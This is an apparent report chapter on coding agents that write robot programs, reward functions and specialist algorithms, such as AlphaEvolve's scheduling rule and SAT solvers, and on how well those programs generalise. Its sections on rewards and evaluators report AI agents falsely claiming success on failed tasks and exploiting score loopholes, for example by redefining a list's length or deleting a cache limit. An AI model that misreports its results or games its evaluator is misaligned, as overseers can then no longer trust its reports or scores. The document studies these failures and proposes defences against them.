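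The problems require deciding both what to do and how to move. To reach a block behind obstacles, for instance, a robot has to choose which obstacle to move first and from which side to grip it. The agents could experiment in a simulator but could not read its source code, and their only other tools were a programming language and two mathematics libraries. The hand-engineered planners in the comparison came with human-made descriptions of possible actions, along with functions for carrying them out.

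On the 16 types of problem that had such a planner, the planners solved 47 percent of the examples. Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56 percent, those by Claude Opus 5 solved 82 percent, and those by GPT-6 Astra solved 95 percent. The programs were also faster. On problems that came in several sizes, Astra's programs took half a second of computation per example, while the planners took 29 seconds.

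Merler and colleagues' agents had fewer human-made functions than the models in CaP-X but did far better. They were newer models and could practice before submitting a program, whereas a model at level S4 got one attempt. They also received the exact position of every object, so they never had to interpret an image. How much a model needs human-made functions therefore depends partly on how strong it is and how much it can practice, at least when perception is not a problem.

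With practice, the agents could build some of the tools they lacked. In a task with a shelf, Opus wrote a geometric model of the robot's arm from general knowledge, had the robot hold a cube, and compared the cube's predicted and actual positions as the arm moved. Adjusting six numbers in the model cut the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimeters. Opus then used the corrected model to calculate the joint angles it needed.

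The results varied between runs. Opus's five programs for the shelf task ranged from no successes to a perfect score, and the worst never identified the shelf where the cubes belonged. A buyer should therefore commission several programs, at an affordable $20 each, and test them separately. Even Astra's programs succeeded only 14 percent of the time at scooping and pouring in three dimensions and 3 percent of the time at one sweeping task.

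*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made perception part of the test again. Its agents see ordinary color images, with no depth sensor and no separate networks for finding objects or proposing grasps. They have to match points across camera views, estimate positions from them and decide where to grip. Across nine combinations of model and software, success on 25 simulated tasks ranged from 2.7 to 73.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra had the top score and solved 22 tasks at least once in three attempts. Each task always started from the same scene, so the score does not measure how well an agent copes with new scenes.

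In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the agent was never confirmed to have reached the right place. In 77, it got there but was never confirmed to have control of the object. In another 122, it reached the right place but did not finish the step or later undid it. The best agents failed less often at reaching the right place, and more than half of their failures came later, in holding and placing objects.

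### Having a model write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. They cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent considered their own rewards suboptimal. Eureka automates that trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do.
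2. It proposes 16 reward functions, written as ordinary code with separately named components.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate neural network with each reward function that runs.
4. A fixed measure of success, supplied by people, scores the trained networks.
5. The software reports how the best reward's components and the success score changed during training.
6. GPT-4 uses this report to propose 16 revised versions of the best reward, and the cycle repeats.

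If $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the network that results from training on reward $R$, and $F$ is the measure of success, the search looks for the reward code that makes

$$F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

as large as possible. Five rounds of 16 proposals mean up to 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task.

The machine-written rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks, including all nine from one benchmark and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. The training settings favored the human rewards because experts had tuned the settings to work with them. When GPT-4 saw only the success score, without the component reports, average performance on the first benchmark fell by 28.6 percent. As with game replays, the extra detail helped the model find what to fix.

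One printed example, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target position, shows how the code changed. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as a finger gets closer. The later reward is

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30d} + 0.3\,e^{-10g} - 0.2\,p(\omega),$$

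where $d$ measures how far the object is from its target orientation, $g$ is the distance to the nearest fingertip and $\omega$ is how fast the object is turning. The code calls $p$ a penalty on speed and sets it to $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ when $\omega$ is above 0.5, and to zero otherwise. But this penalty is greatest just above the limit and almost disappears at high speeds. Anyone who reads the line carefully can see that it does not do what its name suggests. They still cannot tell from the formula how a network trained on it will move the hand.

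Eureka used a model that is now more than three years old, and current models should write better reward code. They would still need a good measure of success, because the search can only improve what $F$ measures. When Ma and colleagues used written human comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, it scored a little lower on speed than the one trained on the best automatic reward. But most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower runner, which had a safer and steadier gait.

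Like data cleaning, reward writing is a job in which cheap AI labor lowers the cost of a learned system.

### Rewards met in unintended ways

Reward designers often add components to guide learning, such as points for moving towards an object before the robot has learned to grasp it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every such component gives the learner something new to exploit. The Humanoid controller in the previous section exploited its bonus for staying upright by collecting it while drifting backward. Machine-written rewards have the same weakness, and a search like Eureka's adds to it by trying dozens of formulas and keeping whichever scores best on $F$, even if the resulting behavior exploits a flaw in $F$.

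A simple reward for reaching the goal leaves fewer loopholes but does not specify the method. In one of Merler and colleagues' tasks, meant to involve scooping and pouring, every agent moved the whole tray at once instead of scooping. In another, which called for sweeping cubes into a drawer, Astra's best program picked them up instead and solved every example. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the robot's owner needs. Picking up the cubes is sensible if they only have to end up in the drawer, but a robot that learned to tip over a tray might be useless if the container is fixed to the floor.

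Agents can also misreport success. On CodeActionBench, where a hidden program checks the final result, Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with the benchmark's own software and 11 of 41 with Anthropic's. A training system that accepted such claims as evidence would reward the agent for making them.

Fan and colleagues designed their reward to discourage this. If the robot completes the task, the attempt earns 1 when the model declares the task finished and 0.25 when it doesn't. The penalty is 0.1 for running out of time or steps and 0.3 for declaring an unfinished task complete. During training, false declarations on the held-out tasks fell from 7.1 to 2.1 percent of attempts.

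They also had to assign credit carefully within an attempt. A separate network, called a critic, estimated how much each step had improved the chance of success. When they included the number of actions already taken in the critic's input, it used the count to track elapsed time and gave less credit to steps in which the model only looked at the scene. They removed the counts and gave the critic only the physical state.

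*RHyVE* (2026) treats machine-written rewards as hypotheses that need verification. Part of that verification must be independent of the measure that guided the search, because the search has already fitted the reward to that measure. This independent verification can come from a hidden check like the one in CodeActionBench, or from people who watch the robot and know what it is meant to do.

### Learned perception and explicit logic

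Most robot programs of this kind combine neural networks with explicit code. In CaP-X, a typical program for picking up an object sends the camera image and the object's name to a perception network, which marks the object's pixels. Another network proposes and scores grasps, and explicit code then chooses one. One program chose the highest-scoring grasp in which the gripper would approach within 60 degrees of straight down, because an approach from the side is less reliable on a table. If no grasp met that condition, it took the highest-scoring one overall.

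A reviewer can read that rule, check the angle and decide whether the fallback is safe, but cannot tell from the code why the grasp network scored one proposal above another or when the perception network will mistake the soup for tomato sauce. The robot can therefore put the wrong can in the basket even when its program runs exactly as written.

Other hybrids rely more on neural networks. Fu and colleagues found code brittle for tasks that need constant adjustment during contact, such as inserting or pouring, and proposed that the code call a vision-language-action model for those movements. Fan and colleagues list one such system, which combines Claude Opus 4.7 with π₀.₅ and scores 87.7 percent on the three LIBERO-PRO groups. The code selects the next step and determines whether to retry, while trained weights produce the movement.

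The designs differ in how much a reviewer can read before the robot starts work.

| Design | What controls the robot | What a reviewer can read in advance | What is in trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen program, as in Merler and colleagues | The program | The whole policy | Nothing in the simulation, though a real robot would need perception |
| Code written during the task, as in Fan and colleagues | A language model and the programs it writes | The available functions and their limits | The choice of each next step, and perception |
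| Code that calls a learned skill | A program or language model, plus a movement network | The functions and any fixed rules for calling the skill | The movement, and perception |
| Machine-written reward, as in Ma and colleagues | A neural network | The reward function | The whole policy |

In agents that write code as they work, much of the competence is in the language model. CodeActionBench gives all its agents the same functions, yet their success rates range from 2.7 to 73.3 percent. Fan and colleagues kept the functions fixed while training raised their model's score from zero to 73.8 percent. The programs are a useful record of what the robot tried, but a reviewer cannot predict from them what the model will write next. Once a program is frozen, its competence and its mistakes are both in the code. In a task with colored blocks, for example, a reviewer could see in the code that Astra's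 programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the data, a rule that worked for four cubes but failed every time there were twenty.

Even when a language model chooses every action, engineers can write fixed limits into the functions it has to use. Liang and colleagues rejected generated code that tried to import packages or run hidden commands, which protects the computer but does not stop the arm from hitting someone. Fan and colleagues' movement function checks for collisions between parts of the robot, monitors force and normally stops at first contact, whatever program the model has written. People can inspect and test that safeguard without understanding the model. However, it also prevents their robot from wiping a table, which requires steady downward pressure.

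## Searching for specialist algorithms and models with an automatic score

The kind of search Eureka used to find reward functions can also look directly for a finished program. With a reliable automatic score, it can produce specialist algorithms, such as a rule for assigning work to computers. Agents can also use a score to design and train narrow neural networks.

### How evolutionary program search works

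In an evolutionary program search, a language model repeatedly edits programs, and the surrounding software keeps the promising ones as material for further edits. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the later system works:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
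2. The software stores the program and its scores in a database.
3. It picks one program from the database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
4. A language model proposes an edit to the parent, usually as blocks of old code with their replacements.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program. Candidates that fail small, quick tests never reach the slower ones.
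6. The new program joins the database with its scores, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The parent sometimes has a lower score than the best program. The database keeps a variety of good programs because a search that edits only the current best one can get stuck on a design that small changes can't improve. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier results, it did worse on both of their test problems.

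For mathematical problems, the evolving program is often itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this approach uses the compute-heavy language model only to design the procedure, which then runs at scale with little compute.

FunSearch worked on the same principle but was much more limited. Novikov and colleagues list the differences.

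| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Evaluating a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can take hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, with a clear benefit |
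| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Detailed context and feedback as well |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

*Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), a critical review by a New York University computer scientist, calls the drop from millions of candidates to thousands remarkable. The drop makes such a search practical for a much wider range of problems. If each evaluation takes an hour on one machine, a million candidates need 114 years of machine time, while 5,000 need about seven months, or just over two days on 100 machines.

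### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs processing power and memory. If jobs use up a machine's memory while some of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no other job can run there. Borg therefore needs a rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job.

Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine the score

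$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to their smallest value when $c = m$, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.25$ and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores −4.875. Putting the job there would leave 56 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it. A machine with exactly 2 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −4, so the rule ranks a perfect fit below the roomier first machine.

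The search started from Borg's existing rule, and a simulator scored candidates on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the existing rule, so Google introduced it throughout its data centers. Measurements there confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025. In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7 percent would be the capacity of 7,000 machines, so even an expensive search could pay for itself.

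Google also considered deep reinforcement learning for this job. Novikov and colleagues report that the explicit rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no scores for the reinforcement learner, so we don't know how much better the rule performed. Still, engineers chose explicit code over a neural network for this production system partly because people could read it. But the rule is only a four-term formula, and an evolved program of several hundred lines may be much harder to understand.

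Borg also limits the harm a bad rule could do, because it first finds the machines that can run the job and uses the rule only to rank them. The rule could waste capacity, but it could not put a job on a machine without enough memory.

### Other algorithms in use

AlphaEvolve also improved the code that trains Google's Gemini models. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which the software splits into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the hardware. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to search for a rule for choosing tile sizes, and Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the multiplication 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The search took days, compared with several months for engineers.

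Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, lists more uses. A new rule for reorganizing stored data in Spanner, Google's database system, reduced by 20 percent the extra data the system writes. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the logistics company FM Logistic made its routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its already heavily optimized solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year.

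These results show that evolved algorithms can be useful, but not how much work and computation they took to find. Davis complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind had not published how much human time, computation and trial and error its results had taken, or described the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve found no improvement. The 2026 update doesn't supply this information. Davis also called the range of suitable problems remarkably narrow and saw little reason to expect results in science outside mathematics. The update weakens that criticism, since its examples include DNA sequencing and quantum circuits.

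### Heuristics for about a cent

Problems like Borg's are too hard to solve exactly at full size, so engineers rely on heuristics. Automatic heuristic design uses software to write them. The older approach, genetic programming, evolved programs, but experts had to design many of its components. Language models can now propose the changes to the programs.

Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AHD Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to design heuristics. The model can inspect sample problems, test candidate heuristics and decide what to try next. A short design run cost a cent or less in model use, and a longer one with 100 evaluations cost three or four cents, not counting the computation for the tests.

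The table compares its heuristics from the longer design runs with standard heuristics and with neural networks trained for the same kinds of problem. It shows how far each method's solutions were from the best reference solution.

| Problem | Size | Standard heuristic | Agent's heuristic | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | 100 stops | 24.1% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| Shortest round trip | 200 stops | 25.2% | 15.1% | 20.4% |
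| Delivery routes for trucks with limited capacity | 200 stops | 32.0% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Most prizes within a travel limit | 200 stops | 41.4% | 10.5% | 14.7% |
| Most valuable items within several limits | 300 items | 8.1% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Fewest bins for a set of items | 2,000 items | 4.6% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The agent's heuristics were much better than the standard ones in every row and beat the trained networks in three of the six. A buyer who uses a simple hand-written rule therefore has good reason to try this method, but one with a trained network might gain nothing. The bin-packing row covers only one way of generating items, and a heuristic tuned to it could do worse on items with a different mix of sizes.

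### Specialist solvers for $37

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write a separate program for each narrow class of SAT problems. Solving a SAT problem means deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and nearly everyone relies on general solvers that experts have refined for decades.

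Green and colleagues argue that this kind of specialization suits tasks with three features: varied inputs, a measurable goal, and answers that are easy to check. SAT has all three, and users can check the answers without trusting the machine-written solver. Anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. When a solver reports that no solution exists, it also produces a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks.

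The researchers took 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin. For each family, they gave 80 percent of the formulas to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the rest for testing. The agent had up to two hours of working time and ten evaluations. One of the resulting programs recognizes formulas that describe placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that they have no solution because the rooks would not fit in the rows.

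These specialists beat the best of four recent competition winners on 121 of the 189 families and scored five times better on average, including the time needed to check answers. The best winner was chosen separately for each family, and the score combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas. A general solver built from more than 100 prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

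An average run cost $37, took an hour and a half and improved the score 4.4-fold. The fivefold figure comes from choosing the best of three runs for each family, so it cost about $110. If the general solver takes $t$ seconds per formula, the specialist is $k$ times faster and building it takes $S$ seconds, then the time spent on building pays off after

$$N = \frac{S}{t\,(1 - 1/k)}$$

formulas. With $S = 5{,}400$, $t = 10$ and $k = 5$, that is 675 formulas. Green and colleagues simulated the choice in more detail, including options such as running several general solvers at once. For more than 2,000 formulas, building a specialist was the best choice for most families, whatever the size of the machine.

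The advantage often shrank in practice. Of five real systems given specialists, only the two that check circuits became faster on new inputs than with their existing methods. Some of the others use solvers in ways that the specialists don't support, such as adding to a formula step by step. In one of the 189 families, the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver because a test formula had renamed variables and reordered parts, changes the agent had never seen in that family.

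### Narrow networks that agents design and train

Agents can also build specialist models by writing the code that prepares the data and trains a network. MLE-Bench tests this whole process on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. It compares the agent's predictions with the human leaderboard.

In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a list of what might be limiting its model's performance, with possible remedies and its confidence in each. It tests one remedy at a time and updates its confidence after each experiment. With 24 hours and one graphics processor per task, it earned a medal in 70.7 percent of the competitions. With 48 hours, it earned one in 76 percent and beat the median human entry in 84 percent. ML-Master, a 2025 system with a 12-hour limit, earned medals in 29.3 percent.

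Medals are a rough measure of quality. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that in one competition 150 teams had perfect scores, so a model that scored 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal. In its own tests, one agent won twice as many gold medals as another but ranked lower on average. The median comparison avoids this problem, and it also suggests that agents can now do much of the routine work of building a predictive model.

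Agents do less well when training language models. In PostTrainBench, an agent trains a base language model for a single purpose, such as mathematics, medical conversations or function calling (sending correctly formatted requests to other software). Chen and colleagues report that models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4 on function calling, compared with 85.0 for the developers' general-purpose versions of the same base models. On the other six tests, no agent's models matched the developers' versions. Function calling depends heavily on learning a format, which may be why a few hours of narrow training were enough.

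Agents can also improve existing networks. AlphaEvolve changed a network that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and Google DeepMind reports that errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30 percent. AlphaEvolve also improved a network that plans power flow in electricity grids. That network found a workable plan in more than 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

### Comparing narrow models with general ones

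Google needs to detect requests to Gemini that seek help with cyberattacks. Having another language model judge each request might double the cost of serving it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method that uses probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers Gemini computes internally as it processes a request. The researchers designed some probes and had AlphaEvolve develop others from a standard design.

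The best probes judged the requests with about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. AlphaEvolve's best design did better than the earlier types of probe. But that saving assumes Gemini is processing the request anyway, because the probe reuses Gemini's internal numbers. A company that had to run a large model just to supply those numbers would save far less.

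A combined system accepted the probe's answer when the probe's confidence was high and sent the request to Flash otherwise. Sending 8 percent of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide. A cheaper version, which cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for every request, also did better than Flash alone.

For some tasks, speed matters more than cost. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compares a tiny network trained for the shooting game DOOM with general language models thousands of times its size. The small network played better and took 31 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, while the language models took 0.65 to 13.3 seconds. A delay of a tenth of a second makes human players of such games much less accurate.

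Small learned models weaken the case for explicit rules. In the repair-routing example, the learned system cost a cent per request to run. If an agent trained a small network that cost as little to run as the rules, engineering labor would have to cost about $12.20 an hour for the rules to break even, down from $17.70, even if the network saved nothing on data or training. Cheap AI labor may therefore revive specialist systems but not hand-built ones.

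### When the score leaves something out

All these searches need an evaluator that can judge candidates without human help. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement rules out tasks that need manual experiments. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on an open version of AlphaEvolve, people have to design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand and deal with its unusual cases.

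Even a rare loophole is dangerous in a large search. If each of $N$ candidates has an independent chance $q$ of exploiting it, the chance that at least one will is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand and 5,000 candidates, that is more than 99 percent. Selection then makes the problem worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with a falsely high score can become the parent of many later ones and make the rest of the search meaningless. It proposes having a second agent read each candidate's code and bar any that cheat from becoming parents.

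*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes such cheating as a frequent problem. In one case the system created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. An AI critic that looked for common loopholes before each search caught many of them, but others still appeared during the searches.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple failure of automatic scoring. When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results in a cache that can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers were evolving a rule for which entries to discard. One edit deleted the code that limited how many entries the rule could keep. The rule then kept everything and scored highly because the model had lost no information. The evaluator had measured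 the quality of the model's answers without checking that the cache had shrunk. The researchers fixed this by having it check the number of entries first and reject any rule that keeps too many.

The researchers also ran into a problem that involved no cheating. An early rule, evolved in tests that discarded 12 percent of the cache, scored 85.5 on them. With 25 percent discarded, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods, and with 83 percent discarded, about 40 points. The score had never covered those conditions. The researchers switched to tests that discarded far more and reconsidered which signals the rule should use. Their new starting rule scored about 91.2 before the search began, and the search added only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement came from people deciding what to measure and where to search.

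The SAT experiments had a similar gap, because the agents' score counted the time to solve a formula but not the time to check the answer. For one family of formulas, an agent wrote a solver that scored more than 900 times better than the general one, but its proofs took so long to check that it was more than three times worse overall. Green and colleagues also read the records of all their runs, found seven that broke the rules, and repeated those runs.

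AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, but someone still has to think of those qualities. In the repair-routing example, a score based on average response time could favor a rule that leaves a few remote customers waiting for weeks. The company's dispatchers would never allow that, but their knowledge has no effect on the search until someone adds it to the evaluator.

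## Testing the system outside the cases it was built for

An evaluator can only score a program under the conditions the evaluator includes. The repair-routing program may do well on last year's requests but fail when a flood triples the number of calls or a new type of boiler appears. Critics of 1980s expert systems complained most about this brittleness. Programs written by coding agents often fail in the same way, but agents can now repair some of these failures very cheaply.

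### Why rule systems break

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limits. MYCIN showed the second problem. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but it could not represent death.

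Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at the edge. They suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles, because its builders had assumed that every patient would be a living thing but had not written a rule to that effect. People's competence declines more gradually because they can draw on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, look for the electrical equivalent of a leaking pipe, or switch the device off and on.

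Lenat hoped that Cyc's large store of common sense would give programs the same protection. Today's language models have much of this knowledge, and would not diagnose a car with measles. But a frozen program contains only what the agent wrote into it. The agent can use its common sense while writing the rules, but the program can't draw on it later when a case comes up that nobody expected.

John Holland, the computer scientist who created genetic algorithms, wanted rule systems to adapt by themselves. The MacArthur Foundation's *About John's Work* describes his classifier systems as sets of interacting condition-action rules that can learn suitable behavior and test new behavior without breaking down. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* quotes a 1986 book by Holland and colleagues, which says that such systems avoid the brittleness of most expert systems because they generate new rules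 and test existing ones. A coding agent can also generate and test rules, but it usually does so before release. After that, the rules don't change until someone starts a repair.

Rare exceptions are another cause of failure. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that doubling that number would close much of the remaining gap to full expertise. This is plausible for a narrow task that stays the same, but other tasks may have an almost endless number of exceptions. Suppose a task has a million possible exceptions, and the $k$th most common one occurs with frequency proportional to $1/k$. Rules for the 1,000 most common would cover 52 percent of the exceptional cases that come up. Ten thousand rules would cover 68 percent, and 100,000 would cover 84 percent. If labor became 100 times cheaper, a builder who could afford 1,000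 rules could afford 100,000, but would still miss about one exceptional case in six.

### How interactions among rules multiply

Rules that work separately can fail together. In Weng's Breakout program, the rule that broke the ball out of a repeating path later pulled the paddle out of position. A system with $n$ rules has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of rules, so 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 interacts harmfully, that system has about five bad pairs. Doubling the number of rules to 2,000 raises the total to 1,999,000 pairs and about 20 bad ones. Some failures need three rules to combine, and 1,000 rules make more than 166 million groups of three.

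Software like the MYCIN group's can find rules that contradict each other as written, but it can't find interactions that appear only when the program runs, as in Breakout. If the rules depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,048,576 possible situations, and 1,000 different tests cover less than 0.1% of them.

Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of rule pairs to test. Twenty modules of 50 rules contain 24,500 pairs within modules, about 5 percent of the number in the undivided system. Engineers still have to test how the modules affect one another, but they can do this at a small number of defined connections. This benefit disappears if rules in one module depend on details inside another.

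Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that builders can never be sure in advance how a system will use the knowledge already in it. A new rule can therefore expose an old assumption that had done no harm until then.

### Changing what the program can see

Zhang and colleagues tested some of their machine-written programs in conditions the agent had not prepared them for. In the grid world DoorKey, the character normally sees a square of 7 by 7 cells, and the programs succeeded every time with that view. They never succeeded when the view was reduced to 5 by 5 cells or expanded to the whole grid, even though the whole grid provided more information.

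The programs failed because they misread their input. They receive the view as one long list of numbers, and changing the view moves each cell to a different place in the list. The full view also uses fixed map directions, while the usual view turns with the character.

The researchers then gave a coding agent the old program, the simulator's source code and a description of the new view, and asked for one revision. The agent could not run the program, even on made-up inputs. The revised programs succeeded in every DoorKey test with both views. Across all four grid tasks, one revision raised the success rate with the new views from at most 11.3 percent to between 98.7 and 100 percent.

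The results in StarCraft were less even. The researchers changed each unit's sight range from 9 map units to 15 or 5 but kept the input format the same. Stalkers shoot from a distance, and zealots fight at close range. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | Sight radius | Trained network | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 15 | 66.0 | 100 | 100 |
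| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 5 | 83.7 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 15 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 71.3 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 5 | 95.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 15 | 21.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 5 | 31.0 | 5.7 | 34.0 |

The battle of 8 marines against 9 shows how an unstated assumption can ruin a good program. Units can shoot enemies up to 6 map units away, so they can see every enemy in range when their sight radius is 9, but not when it is 5. The game still lists unseen enemies in range as available to attack, but the program that Zhang and colleagues print for this battle targets only visible ones, so its marines keep walking when they could be firing. This probably explains much of the fall to 4 percent.

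One revision did not solve that problem, and another lowered the marine program's win rate with a radius of 15 from 97.7 percent of battles to 71.3 percent. An agent that could run both versions would have noticed the drop.

The network's scores do not show how it would perform without retraining. Zhang and colleagues state that they trained the learned baselines separately for each view size in BabyAI, a set of tasks where a character follows written instructions. They are less explicit about the grid worlds and StarCraft. The grid-world network takes a fixed number of inputs, so they must have trained a new one when the view changed size. In StarCraft the input kept its length, so they could have reused the original network, but the scores were higher with a radius of 5 than with the original 9 on all three maps. This would be surprising if the network had trained only with the wider view.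 The table therefore probably compares networks trained for about two million steps in the new conditions with programs that had no training in them.

In BabyAI, the agent also wrote a new program for each view. On a task that involves visiting several objects in order, programs with a 3-by-3 view still succeeded every time, but took an average of 136 steps, compared with 60 for the 7-by-7 view. Explicit rules can therefore work with a narrow view if the agent knows about the limit in advance and writes the program to store earlier observations.

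### Battles and rooms of other sizes

In another test, Zhang and colleagues tried the program for 8 marines against 9 in battles of other sizes. The original could not run in any of them because the program, as printed, lists eight marines by number and reads information about allies starting after the first 49 numbers of its input (4 about movement and 5 about each of nine enemies). With eleven enemies, the information about allies starts ten places later.

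After one revision, again without running anything, the program could play in all three new battles.

| Battle | Enemies per friendly marine | Won after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 1.10 | 94.3% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 1.20 | 13.7% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 1.11 | 0% |

The agent had repaired the input in every case, but the tactics worked only in the battle most like the original. The odds were worse with 5 marines against 6, which may partly explain why the tactics failed there. With 27 against 30, the odds were almost the same as in the original battle, so the problem was probably scale, since rules for spreading out and sharing targets among eight marines may not suit 27.

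The test included no trained networks and no programs written from scratch for the new battles, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from reusing old tactics and how much from the difficulty of the battles. An agent that could practice might have done much better.

In a grid world where the character has to avoid moving obstacles, the original program succeeded 83.7 percent of the time when the grid doubled in width and height, but only 15.3 and 18.7 percent of the time in two smaller grids with random starting positions. Revising the program once raised all three success rates to 100 percent.

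### Evolved packing rules on unfamiliar items

The problem also occurs outside game programs. In online bin packing, a program has to put each item into a bin before the next one arrives. Best-Fit, a rule that dates back at least to 1973, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. Several research groups have used language models to evolve rules that beat Best-Fit.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. It measured how many more bins each rule used than the theoretical minimum, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. Best-Fit, a hand-designed rule, came first overall. An evolved rule came second, but most of the other evolved rules did not generalize well.

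The worst performer was a rule that FunSearch had evolved on items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, similar to those in many real scheduling problems. On 10,000 new items of the same kind, it used only 0.37 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.00 percent for Best-Fit. Across the 12 datasets, it averaged 113 percent above the minimum, while Best-Fit averaged 5.9 percent. It was the worst of the ten rules on every dataset, including one with a different Weibull distribution.

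The evolved rule that came second has a much simpler structure. It is a list of thresholds that gives by far the highest scores to bins the new item would almost fill. Its similarity to Best-Fit probably explains why it handled unfamiliar items. Another FunSearch rule was the best of all ten on one dataset but did poorly overall.

A developer's own tests can miss such failures if they vary the conditions too little. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) reported that their evolved rule performed excellently outside its training conditions. Their tests varied the number of items and the bin size, but all the item sizes still came from a Weibull distribution. In the wider test by Sim and colleagues, this rule was not the best on any dataset.

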